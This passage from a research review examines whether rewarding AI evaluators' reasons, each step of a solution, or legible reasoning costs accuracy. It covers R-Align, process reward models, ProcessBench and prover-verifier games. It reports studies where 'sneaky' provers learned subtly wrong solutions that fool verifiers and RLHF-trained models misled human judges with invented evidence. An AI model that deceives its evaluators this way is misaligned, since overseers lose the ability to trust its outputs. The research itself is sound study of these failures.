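| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
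| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 |

For the 14B model, verdict-only training increased spurious correctness by seven to nine points on every benchmark. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points at most, so the main change was in the rationales. On HelpSteer3, the joint score, which is the share of pairs with both a right verdict and an acceptable rationale, fell from 44.5% to 40.1%.

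The 8B model hardly shows this pattern. Spurious correctness fell by about one point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one to two points on the other two benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose by 6.5 points and the joint score rose from 62.4% to 66.1%, so verdict-only training improved the model overall. Lai and colleagues cite the 8B result on PPE-Preference as another example of the trade-off, but the joint score there fell only from 34.1% to 33.5%. Because only one of the two models was clearly affected, the study can't show how common the effect is or whether it depends on model size.

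Sun and colleagues report a possible counterexample. They trained an evaluator without pairs that contrast good and bad rationales for the same right verdict, and its agreement with human reasons still rose from 0.206 to 0.221. Adding those pairs raised it to 0.262. (Their score also depends on the order of the reasons, so it isn't comparable with the 0.251 above.) However, the training without those pairs was probably not a pure test of verdict-only reward, because the model first learned to imitate high-scoring judgments, some of them written by GPT-4o, which could have improved its reasons.

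R-Align clearly reduced spurious correctness, but it affected accuracy less than Wang and colleagues' gated reward did. Compared with verdict-only training, it raised the 14B model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.9 points, and all other gains were less than one point. Sun and colleagues later tested the 8B version on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where it scored 72.8% and 48.6%. Their own verdict-only Qwen3-8B, trained on different data, scored 73.5% and 48.3%.

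### Do worse reasons make a worse training signal?

An evaluator's reasons could matter even if nobody reads them. An evaluator that prefers answers with bullet points will often be right on a benchmark where the better answers happen to have them. A policy trained on its verdicts can then earn rewards by adding bullet points to poor answers. A rationale that mentions only the bullet points would be a warning of this risk, provided it reflects how the evaluator decides.

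Lai and colleagues first noticed the problem when comparing Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised evaluator from another group. Their accuracy was within a point on all three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, against 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. When the researchers trained a policy with each evaluator, rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the quality of the other fell sharply. The evaluators also differ in size and training, so their rationales may not be the cause of the different results.

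The researchers then used each of their Qwen evaluators to train a separate policy, starting from Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the evaluator compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy earned +1 if the evaluator preferred its answer, and −1 if the evaluator didn't or if the answer was much too long. The evaluator's rationale never reached the policy. The last column shows each policy's average score on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and conversation. The starting model scored 53.9.

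| Evaluator | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Joint score on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict-only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict-only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

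Across the evaluators tested, the policies' scores correlated at 0.947 with the evaluators' joint scores on HelpSteer3 but at only 0.366 with their accuracy. Lai and colleagues conclude that the joint score is a much better guide to how useful an evaluator will be in training.

That contrast depends heavily on one evaluator. The published correlations fit seven data points, the six in the table plus RRM-32B, whose policy would have scored about 54.8. Without RRM-32B, the correlation is 0.90 for the joint score and 0.81 for accuracy. With only six points, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.98, so these data can't show which measure predicts better.

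The two Qwen3-14B evaluators without R-Align provide a more direct test. Verdict-only training made the rationales worse, and the joint score fell by more than four points. But the policy trained with this evaluator scored 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 obtained with the untrained evaluator. This doesn't support the paper's claim that spurious correctness directly drives a decline in the policy, at least for a seven-point increase in spurious correctness.

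The best evidence that rationales matter comes from the 8B evaluators. R-Align and verdict-only training produced nearly equal accuracy on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with the R-Align evaluator scored 2.1 points higher. Unless that gap is just variation between runs, benchmark accuracy evidently doesn't fully predict how these evaluators behave in training. The R-Align policy did worse on a test of following precise instructions, where it scored 26.9 and the verdict-only policy scored 30.3, both below the starting model's 32.0.

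In two other experiments, policies trained with evaluators that gave better reasons performed better, but those evaluators also gave more accurate verdicts, so the better reasons may not explain the improvement. In Wang and colleagues' test, the policy trained with the gated evaluator scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% with the verdict-only evaluator. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error ranges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared its policies head to head. Averaged over four AI judges, the policy whose evaluator was trained with the bonus for matching human critiques won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%.

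### How good are the reference reasons?

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for R-Align's benchmarks and also graded the evaluators against them. For HelpSteer3, it condensed human annotators' comments. The other two benchmarks record verdicts without reasons, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer was better and asked it to explain why. If it found no important difference, they instructed it to justify the verdict by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting.

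Explanations written this way may not give the reasons behind the original preference. When Gemini 3 Pro judged PPE-Preference without being told the answer, it agreed with the recorded preference only 62.7% of the time. So for over a third of the pairs, it had defended a choice it did not make when judging for itself. An evaluator that gave the true reason could fail the test because Gemini had given a different one. The HelpSteer3 results deserve more weight because those references at least began with human comments.

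Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest spurious correctness of the models tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, as we would expect if it favours reasoning like its own. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 12% when they reasoned at length, far below the Qwen models. Lai and colleagues argue that strong models agree with the references because the underlying logic is fairly objective. This agreement is some evidence that the test measures more than similarity to Gemini, though it could also come from a shared habit of mentioning the same kinds of fault.

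A preference for Gemini's reasoning could make R-Align look better than it is, because R-Align was trained on references that Gemini wrote. That preference is less likely to explain why spurious correctness rose under verdict-only training, because neither the untrained model nor the verdict-only model was rewarded for resembling Gemini.

The researchers checked Gemini's grading against human judgment on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The human graders also compared rationales with the reference, so the result supports Gemini's comparisons but doesn't show that the reference is sound. As Sun and colleagues point out, a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims.

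Estimates of spurious correctness depend on the test. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is 12.4% in R-Align and 26.1% in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Changes within one study are more informative than either figure alone.

Grading without a reference may be even worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly when it judged them directly and 92% when it compared their main points with those in a human critique. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but the gap is large for both models.

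### Why this doesn't settle the main question

These experiments found that rewarding only verdicts could make explanations worse. The concern about better-looking reasoning is that rewarding explanations could make verdicts less accurate. Evidence for the first effect isn't evidence for the second, although the idealised calculation might seem to connect them. In that calculation, rewarding verdicts changes mean rationale quality at a rate of Cov(Q, A), and rewarding quality changes accuracy at the same rate. If verdict-only training lowered quality, that might seem to imply that the covariance is negative and that rewarding quality would lower accuracy.

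That doesn't follow, because the calculation can't produce the decline that Lai and colleagues observed. In the calculation, a verdict-only reward boosts every right judgment of a question equally, so right verdicts become more common but the mix of good and bad rationales behind them stays the same for each question. Spurious correctness could still rise a little overall if the newly right verdicts were on hard questions, where the rationales are worse. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, accuracy rose by 1.4 points. Even if all the extra right verdicts had bad rationales, spurious correctness would have risen only from 40.0% to 41.1%, but it rose to 46.9%. Training must also have changed what the model wrote when it was right, which the calculation leaves out.

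The covariance may well be positive when quality is measured by agreement with human reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. This is partly a result of how quality is measured. The reference reasons support the preferred answer, so an evaluator that makes the same points will usually choose that answer too. Rewarding an evaluator for matching those reasons therefore favours right verdicts in a way that rewarding fluency or detail does not.

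Verdict-only training shows that accuracy and rationale quality can change separately. It made Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate on all three benchmarks but worsened its rationales on all three, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline.

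## Does supervising each step, and not only the answer, cost accuracy?

In mathematics, models trained with guidance on each step of a solution have mostly given final answers at least as accurate as those of models trained on final answers alone. But these experiments labeled each step by whether it was correct, which is a stricter test than whether it looked good. Most of them also involved models that solve problems or choose between solutions, whereas an evaluator's rationale is an argument about someone else's work.

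Outcome supervision means labelling only the final answer, and process supervision means labelling each step. Their labels can disagree even on a short arithmetic problem. Suppose the question is how many pens are left after someone buys 4 packs of 6 and gives away 9.

| Solution | Final answer | First faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 9 = 15 | Right | None |
| 4 × 6 = 26, then 26 − 9 = 15 | Right | Step 1 |
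| 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 9 = 14 | Wrong | Step 2 |

The second solution's two mistakes cancel out, so outcome supervision gives it the same credit as the first. The third gets no credit for its correct multiplication. Process supervision distinguishes all three. Annotators often stop at the first mistake because it is hard to judge a later step that correctly uses a wrong number.

### Two founding experiments

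*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K's school-level word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One solver saw five worked examples and then learned only from its own solutions that reached the right answer. The other learned to imitate complete human-written solutions, so it had guidance on every step.

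Each solver wrote 96 solutions to every question. The researchers chose one by majority vote on the final answer or with the help of a reward model. They trained one reward model on whether solutions reached the right answer, and another on people's marks for each step. Annotators then checked the working in 200 solutions from each system that had reached the right answer.

| What the solver learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
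| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising each step made little difference to the accuracy of the final answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning. In one faulty solution, a solver counting the face masks someone uses in two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

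The figures for faulty working are rough. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one annotator was enough. The gap between the two reward models in the last two rows is too small to interpret. The step-trained model also started as a copy of an answer-trained model, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

The reward model trained on answer labels also learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. Part of the difference may also come from the labels, because a correct first step gets a "wrong" answer label if the solver makes a mistake later, which nobody could predict from the first step.

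In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict these marks, and scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was right. They trained a second verifier on final answers alone.

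Each verifier then picked one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The step-trained verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer-trained verifier and 69.6% for a majority vote. The step-trained verifier's lead grew with the number of solutions, so choosing from more solutions did not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw with their proxies.

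The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, all trained on the same solutions. The large step-trained verifier replaced the human annotators. Step labels again gave the best results. Answer labels worked better when they came from the large verifier than from checking the final answer, probably because the verifier could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

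OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) calls the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a method with safety advantages also improved performance. It adds that nobody yet knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

Lightman and colleagues used their verifiers only to choose between solutions, not to train the solver. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tests solver training on GSM8K with small models. Rewards for steps alone raised accuracy from 33.1% to 63.7%, and rewards for answers alone raised it to 53.8%. A mixture with 90% of the weight on the answer and 10% on the steps reached only 49.3%, less than either reward alone. This odd result suggests that gaps of a few points between these runs may not mean much, but step rewards beat answer rewards by about ten points.

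### Picking answers and finding mistakes

The step-trained verifiers above are process reward models, which score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. Human step labels are expensive, so developers often estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling: a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. This measures whether the solution can still succeed, which can differ from whether the step is correct. For example, a capable model may notice the error in "4 × 6 = 26" and still reach the right answer, so the wrong step is labeled correct.

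*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether evaluators can find mistakes. Experts marked the earliest faulty step, if there was one, in 3,400 solutions written by open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on school-level problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets that include olympiad-level problems. The researchers balanced right and wrong answers and discarded about 30% of the solutions because annotators disagreed, so these percentages are not natural error rates. Still, they show that a right answer is weaker evidence of sound working when the problem is hard.

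ProcessBench scores an evaluator by F1, here the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often it finds the exact first mistake in a faulty solution, and how often it accepts an error-free one. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab ÷ (a + b), which is low if either number is low. One evaluator found the first mistake in 7.4% of the faulty solutions in an olympiad-level set and accepted 93.8% of the error-free ones. The ordinary average of the two accuracies is 50.6%, but the F1 is 13.7%.

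In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team used this test to compare sources of training labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter evaluators on each source, then measured how often each evaluator picked a right answer from eight solutions and how well it located mistakes.

| Source of step labels | Solutions labelled | Picked a right answer | ProcessBench F1 |
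| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo, older dataset | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgments, same data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the evaluators that are better at finding mistakes are worse at picking answers. This reversal is weak evidence, because those three are within a point of one another at picking answers, and the evaluator in the first row is worst at both. The safer conclusion is that evaluators that differ by 16 points at finding mistakes score almost the same at picking answers. None of the four did better than a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

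Zhang and colleagues think the picking test rewards the wrong behaviour, because an evaluator may lose credit for marking down a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. On the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind, every earlier open process reward model they tested found the faulty step less than half the time, on average. Several of these models often gave their lowest score to the last step, which contains the final answer, so they behaved much like outcome reward models.

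Two larger evaluators, with 72 billion parameters each, were about equally good at picking right answers but differed even more in locating mistakes. The outcome reward model picked a right answer 68.9% of the time and the process reward model 69.3%, but their F1 scores for locating mistakes were 38.9 and 78.3. Part of that gap may come from the test, because the outcome reward model was built to score complete solutions and the researchers fed it each solution in pieces to get step scores. Tested this way, it reported mistakes in more than half of the school-level solutions that had none.

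An evaluator can get better at locating mistakes without getting worse at picking right answers. The Qwen team next kept only the solutions on which Monte Carlo labels and a language model's judgment agreed on where the mistake was. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator trained on a larger dataset filtered this way picked a right answer 67.6% of the time and scored 73.5 for locating mistakes, beating all four evaluators in the table on both measures. Combining step and answer labels can also help. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), adding answer labels to an existing method raised its average accuracy at picking solutions from 72.1% to 73.4%, and the paper's own way of combining the two kinds of labels reached 74.4%.

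### Learning to find mistakes from verdicts alone

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding a model only for its final verdict can produce a good step checker. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about a solution, labeled each step and then judged the final answer, and its reward depended only on that last judgment. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model's ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 78.3 of the Qwen team's largest process reward model.

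Some of the gain may have come from learning the task's conventions. Before training, the model scored lower on the school-level problems (52.1) than on the harder MATH problems (70.1), which is hard to explain by poor math ability. But a version of the model without long reasoning also improved, from 63.8 to 77.7, and two older methods that learned from the same answer labels without written reasoning scored below 30.

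Fan and colleagues explain the improvement with a lower bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L

U is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and L is how uncertain the outcome would remain if every step label were known. All three are measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin flip, the trained model is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. Then U = 1, E ≈ 0.47, and L might be 0.1, so the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If a shortcut already predicted the outcome with 90% accuracy, U would be only about 0.47, and the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

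The bound can never exceed one bit, so reasoning could satisfy it by revealing only whether the solution contains a mistake, without showing where the mistake is. The evidence that the model learned to locate mistakes therefore comes from the ProcessBench scores.

The explanation predicts that the effect should weaken on tasks where the steps only loosely determine the result. On tasks where an AI agent uses software tools, the same training improved three models' accuracy at finding the first mistake by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, and one model got worse on one of the four sets. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which supplied that test, reports that models that judge steps well also tend to judge outcomes well, but some models with similar accuracy on outcomes differ markedly in their accuracy on steps.

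Wang and colleagues found that correct preference verdicts often come with flawed reasons, while correct answers to MATH problems rarely do. This difference helps reconcile Fan and colleagues' result with the damage that verdict-only training did to Qwen3-14B's explanations. ProcessBench's higher rate of flawed working behind correct MATH answers may reflect its older solvers and its use of human experts to check the working.

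### When a verdict on a proof must have the right reasons

VerifierBench, part of the *AdvancedMathBench* suite released in July 2026 (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tests evaluators more directly because it scores both their verdicts and their reasons. It uses 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems. Experts identified the first fatal error in each proof and any smaller, fixable errors before it. The evaluator decides whether the proof is valid and explains why, and a meta-judge compares its explanation with the experts' notes.

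The main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of an evaluator's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones, so its balanced F1 was 76.0. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of the two rates, would be 67.2%, but its balanced F1 was only 54.4.

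When the score also counted the evaluators' reasons, balanced F1 fell by an average of 9.0 points across 11 models. GPT-5.5's fell to 64.9. Average accuracy on invalid proofs dropped by 12.3 points. These proofs accounted for almost all of the decline because an evaluator that accepts a valid proof has no error to identify.

The verdicts stayed the same and only the marking changed, so no model became less accurate. A correct rejection earns full marks if the evaluator finds every relevant error, 0.75 if it finds the fatal one but misses a smaller one, and 0.5 if its reasons are poor. Because poor reasons still earn half marks, the 9.0-point fall is not the share of verdicts with bad reasons, and it would have been larger if they had earned nothing. Comparing the two sets of scores shows that GPT-5.5's correct rejections earned about 0.75 on average.

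Accepting bad proofs was the main weakness, although some of these acceptances may be defensible, because a proof with only a small, fixable slip also counts as invalid. False acceptances are especially harmful when an evaluator picks from many attempts. If a solver is right 20% of the time, and the evaluator misjudges 10% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, then 69% of the solutions it accepts are right. A formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that doubling the false acceptances would cut that to 53%, while doubling the false rejections would cut it only to 67%.

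### What carries over to an evaluator's rationale

Models that can write sound steps don't always judge them well. Kong and colleagues compared the two skills on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with balanced F1, partly because some strong solvers rejected too many valid proofs. On the full set, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about matters such as notation. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Nearly 90% of these had faulty reasoning or were incomplete, although GPT-5.5 seldom made such errors in its own proofs.

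Correct steps also guarantee more in a solution than in a rationale. The final answer is the last step of a solution, so if every step is correct, the answer is too. With perfect step labels, no wrong answer could get full marks, and even heavy optimisation would favour right answers. But every claim in a rationale can be true and the judgment still wrong. For example, an evaluator could truthfully write that answer A has a typo and answer B is well organised, then choose B without noticing that B's conclusion is false. Checking each claim would reveal no error, though a coverage score like Sun and colleagues' should reveal the omission.

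A grader that rewards steps for looking good gives up the guarantee even for solutions. Lightman and colleagues made a point of giving annotators solutions that their current verifier rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since each had to contain a mistake the verifier had missed. In small-scale tests, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. Wherever gold labels exist, the same method could find the fluent wrong judgments that would mislead a rationale grader.

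Outside mathematics, a bad process may help produce a good-looking outcome. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manipulates users into reporting greater satisfaction. They therefore expect outcome labels to encourage sound reasoning less in other fields than in mathematics. They also warn that written steps may not reflect the model's internal reasoning, so even perfect step labels would not show that a rationale is faithful.

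The closest evidence about evaluators comes from Kong and colleagues, who trained one proof evaluator with a verdict-only reward and another with a gated reward based on the meta-judge's marks. Scored on verdicts alone, the first reached a balanced F1 of 66.4 and the second 69.0, compared with 61.5 before training. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gap between the two trained evaluators' scores amounts to a handful of verdicts. There is no sign here that rewarding checked reasons made the verdicts worse, but both rewards made the evaluator stricter. It accepted 76.1% of valid proofs before training and about 66% after.

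## Does reasoning that is easier to check cost accuracy?

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school-level mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. The trained model solved more problems than it had before training, but fewer than a copy rewarded only for right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". It may not be inevitable, because a later experiment avoided it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions.

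A solution can be correct at every step and still be too tangled for a reader to check in the time available, so legibility is a different property from the correctness of each step.

### What training on answers did to the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a GPT-4-family model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most important.

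### How the prover-verifier game works

The game has two players. The verifier, which used about a thousandth of the other model's pre-training computation, reads a question and a solution and gives the solution a score. The prover writes solutions, and its prompt tells it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round has two steps:

1. The researchers train a new verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds.
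2. They train a new prover on different problems. In the helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The next verifier then also trains on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

To calculate the reward, the researchers subtract the average verifier score of a batch of solutions from each solution's score. Any solution at or below the average earns −1, whatever its answer. Here is an invented batch of four:

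| Score relative to the average | Final answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2.0 | Right | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| +0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −2.0 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The third solution suggests one way the game could reduce accuracy. It is correct, but the verifier gave it a low score, so the helpful prover gets less reward for it than for the mildly convincing wrong solution above it. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward rule to prioritize being convincing over being correct.

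The researchers also tried a gated reward, which gave a prover the verifier's score only when its answer suited its role, but this worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise these styles instead of checking the mathematics. They may not have found the best settings for the gated reward. The problem comes from training a verifier on the provers' output, so it isn't a reason to avoid gated rewards in general.

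### How large was the tax?

OpenAI says that the game improved accuracy half as much as training on correctness alone did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. If both are right, the model would have started at about 40%.

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's. This result comes from nearly 16,000 judgments by 75 contractors, although the researchers left out problems for which a prover wrote only right or only wrong solutions.

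The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One of its late solutions calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and does the rest of the calculation correctly. In a pilot, ten contractors caught fewer of these mistakes in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

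The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training with a verifier ten times smaller than the prover was unstable and produced weak, illegible provers, while training with one as large as the prover gave high accuracy but poor legibility.

The experiment may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions easier to check. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shared parameters with the sneaky one. The model also had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a clear proof.

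### Rewriting the solution afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They trained a solver, Llama 2 7B, for correctness alone and then kept it fixed. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, and lost reward if it changed the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
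| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could lose almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee saw that its solutions were shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check. The comparison with the ordinary game is also somewhat unfair, because the prover in that game had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of its low score.

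Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the solver's answer. This is a much weaker standard than faithfulness for a rationale, because the translator could reach the same answer through reasoning the solver never used.

### Legible or just persuasive?

If people accept more solutions after training, the solutions may have become clearer or more persuasive. Suppose people originally accept 70% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. If training raises those rates to 90% and 70%, the solutions have become more persuasive, but people are worse at telling right from wrong. Rates of 90% and 15% would mean the solutions had become more legible. Kirchner and colleagues' definition requires the verifier to accept the helpful prover's solutions, which should be right, and to reject wrong solutions from any prover of the same kind.

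When the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, accuracy collapsed, and they stopped each round when it fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally delayed the collapse, and eventually, with some verifiers, accuracy did not fall below 20% in all 8,000 training steps. But a pilot test found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions. Rewarding the prover for convincing text clearly made its answers worse, though the prover is a solver and not an evaluator.

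People can be misled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on rewards that stood in for human approval. In one task, the models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers. The researchers tried two rewards for this task, one learned from people's ratings of such arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. In the other task, the models wrote programs and earned the reward if a program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because the human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

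People then judged 250 outputs from each model and had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
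| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The last column covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became less readable even as people approved more of them, so output can become more persuasive while becoming less legible. The time limits were tight for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. People with more time might have caught more of the invented evidence, though many real readers of a rationale are also short of time.

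Wen et al. and Kirchner et al. both trained models against a fallible reader. But Kirchner et al. also rewarded correct answers and retrained the reader on the solutions that had fooled it, and people's judgments improved.

### A reward for keeping to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much simpler reward for readability. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model earned rewards only for right answers and for putting its reasoning between the correct markers. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, the developers added this to the reward:

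language consistency = words in the target language ÷ all words

Reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 would therefore earn 0.9 on an English question. The developers tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly worse. The paper shows these results as curves and describes the loss only as "slight".

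Comparing the full-sized models can't give a better estimate, because R1's training differed from R1-Zero's in many other ways. R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on a mathematics competition (79.8% against 77.9%) and on one coding benchmark (65.9% against 50.0%), but lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%).

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the choice of language rather than from readability. *Think Natively* (2025) removed a similar reward from the training of a small multilingual model. Accuracy improved, but the model then answered every question in English, which would not have made its answers harder to read for someone who knows English. Consistent language is also a small part of legibility, since a solution written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

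### Measuring legibility

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured legibility by having Gemini 2.5 Pro grade, from 0 to 4, how well a person could follow five models' reasoning. On hard problems that the models had solved, average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%.

These scores don't conflict with the unintelligible solutions that Kirchner and colleagues saw, because the models, training and test were all different. Emmons and colleagues count reasoning as legible if a person can follow it, even if it is confused or explores wrong paths. They excluded wrong answers, so a high score doesn't show that a reader would catch a mistake.

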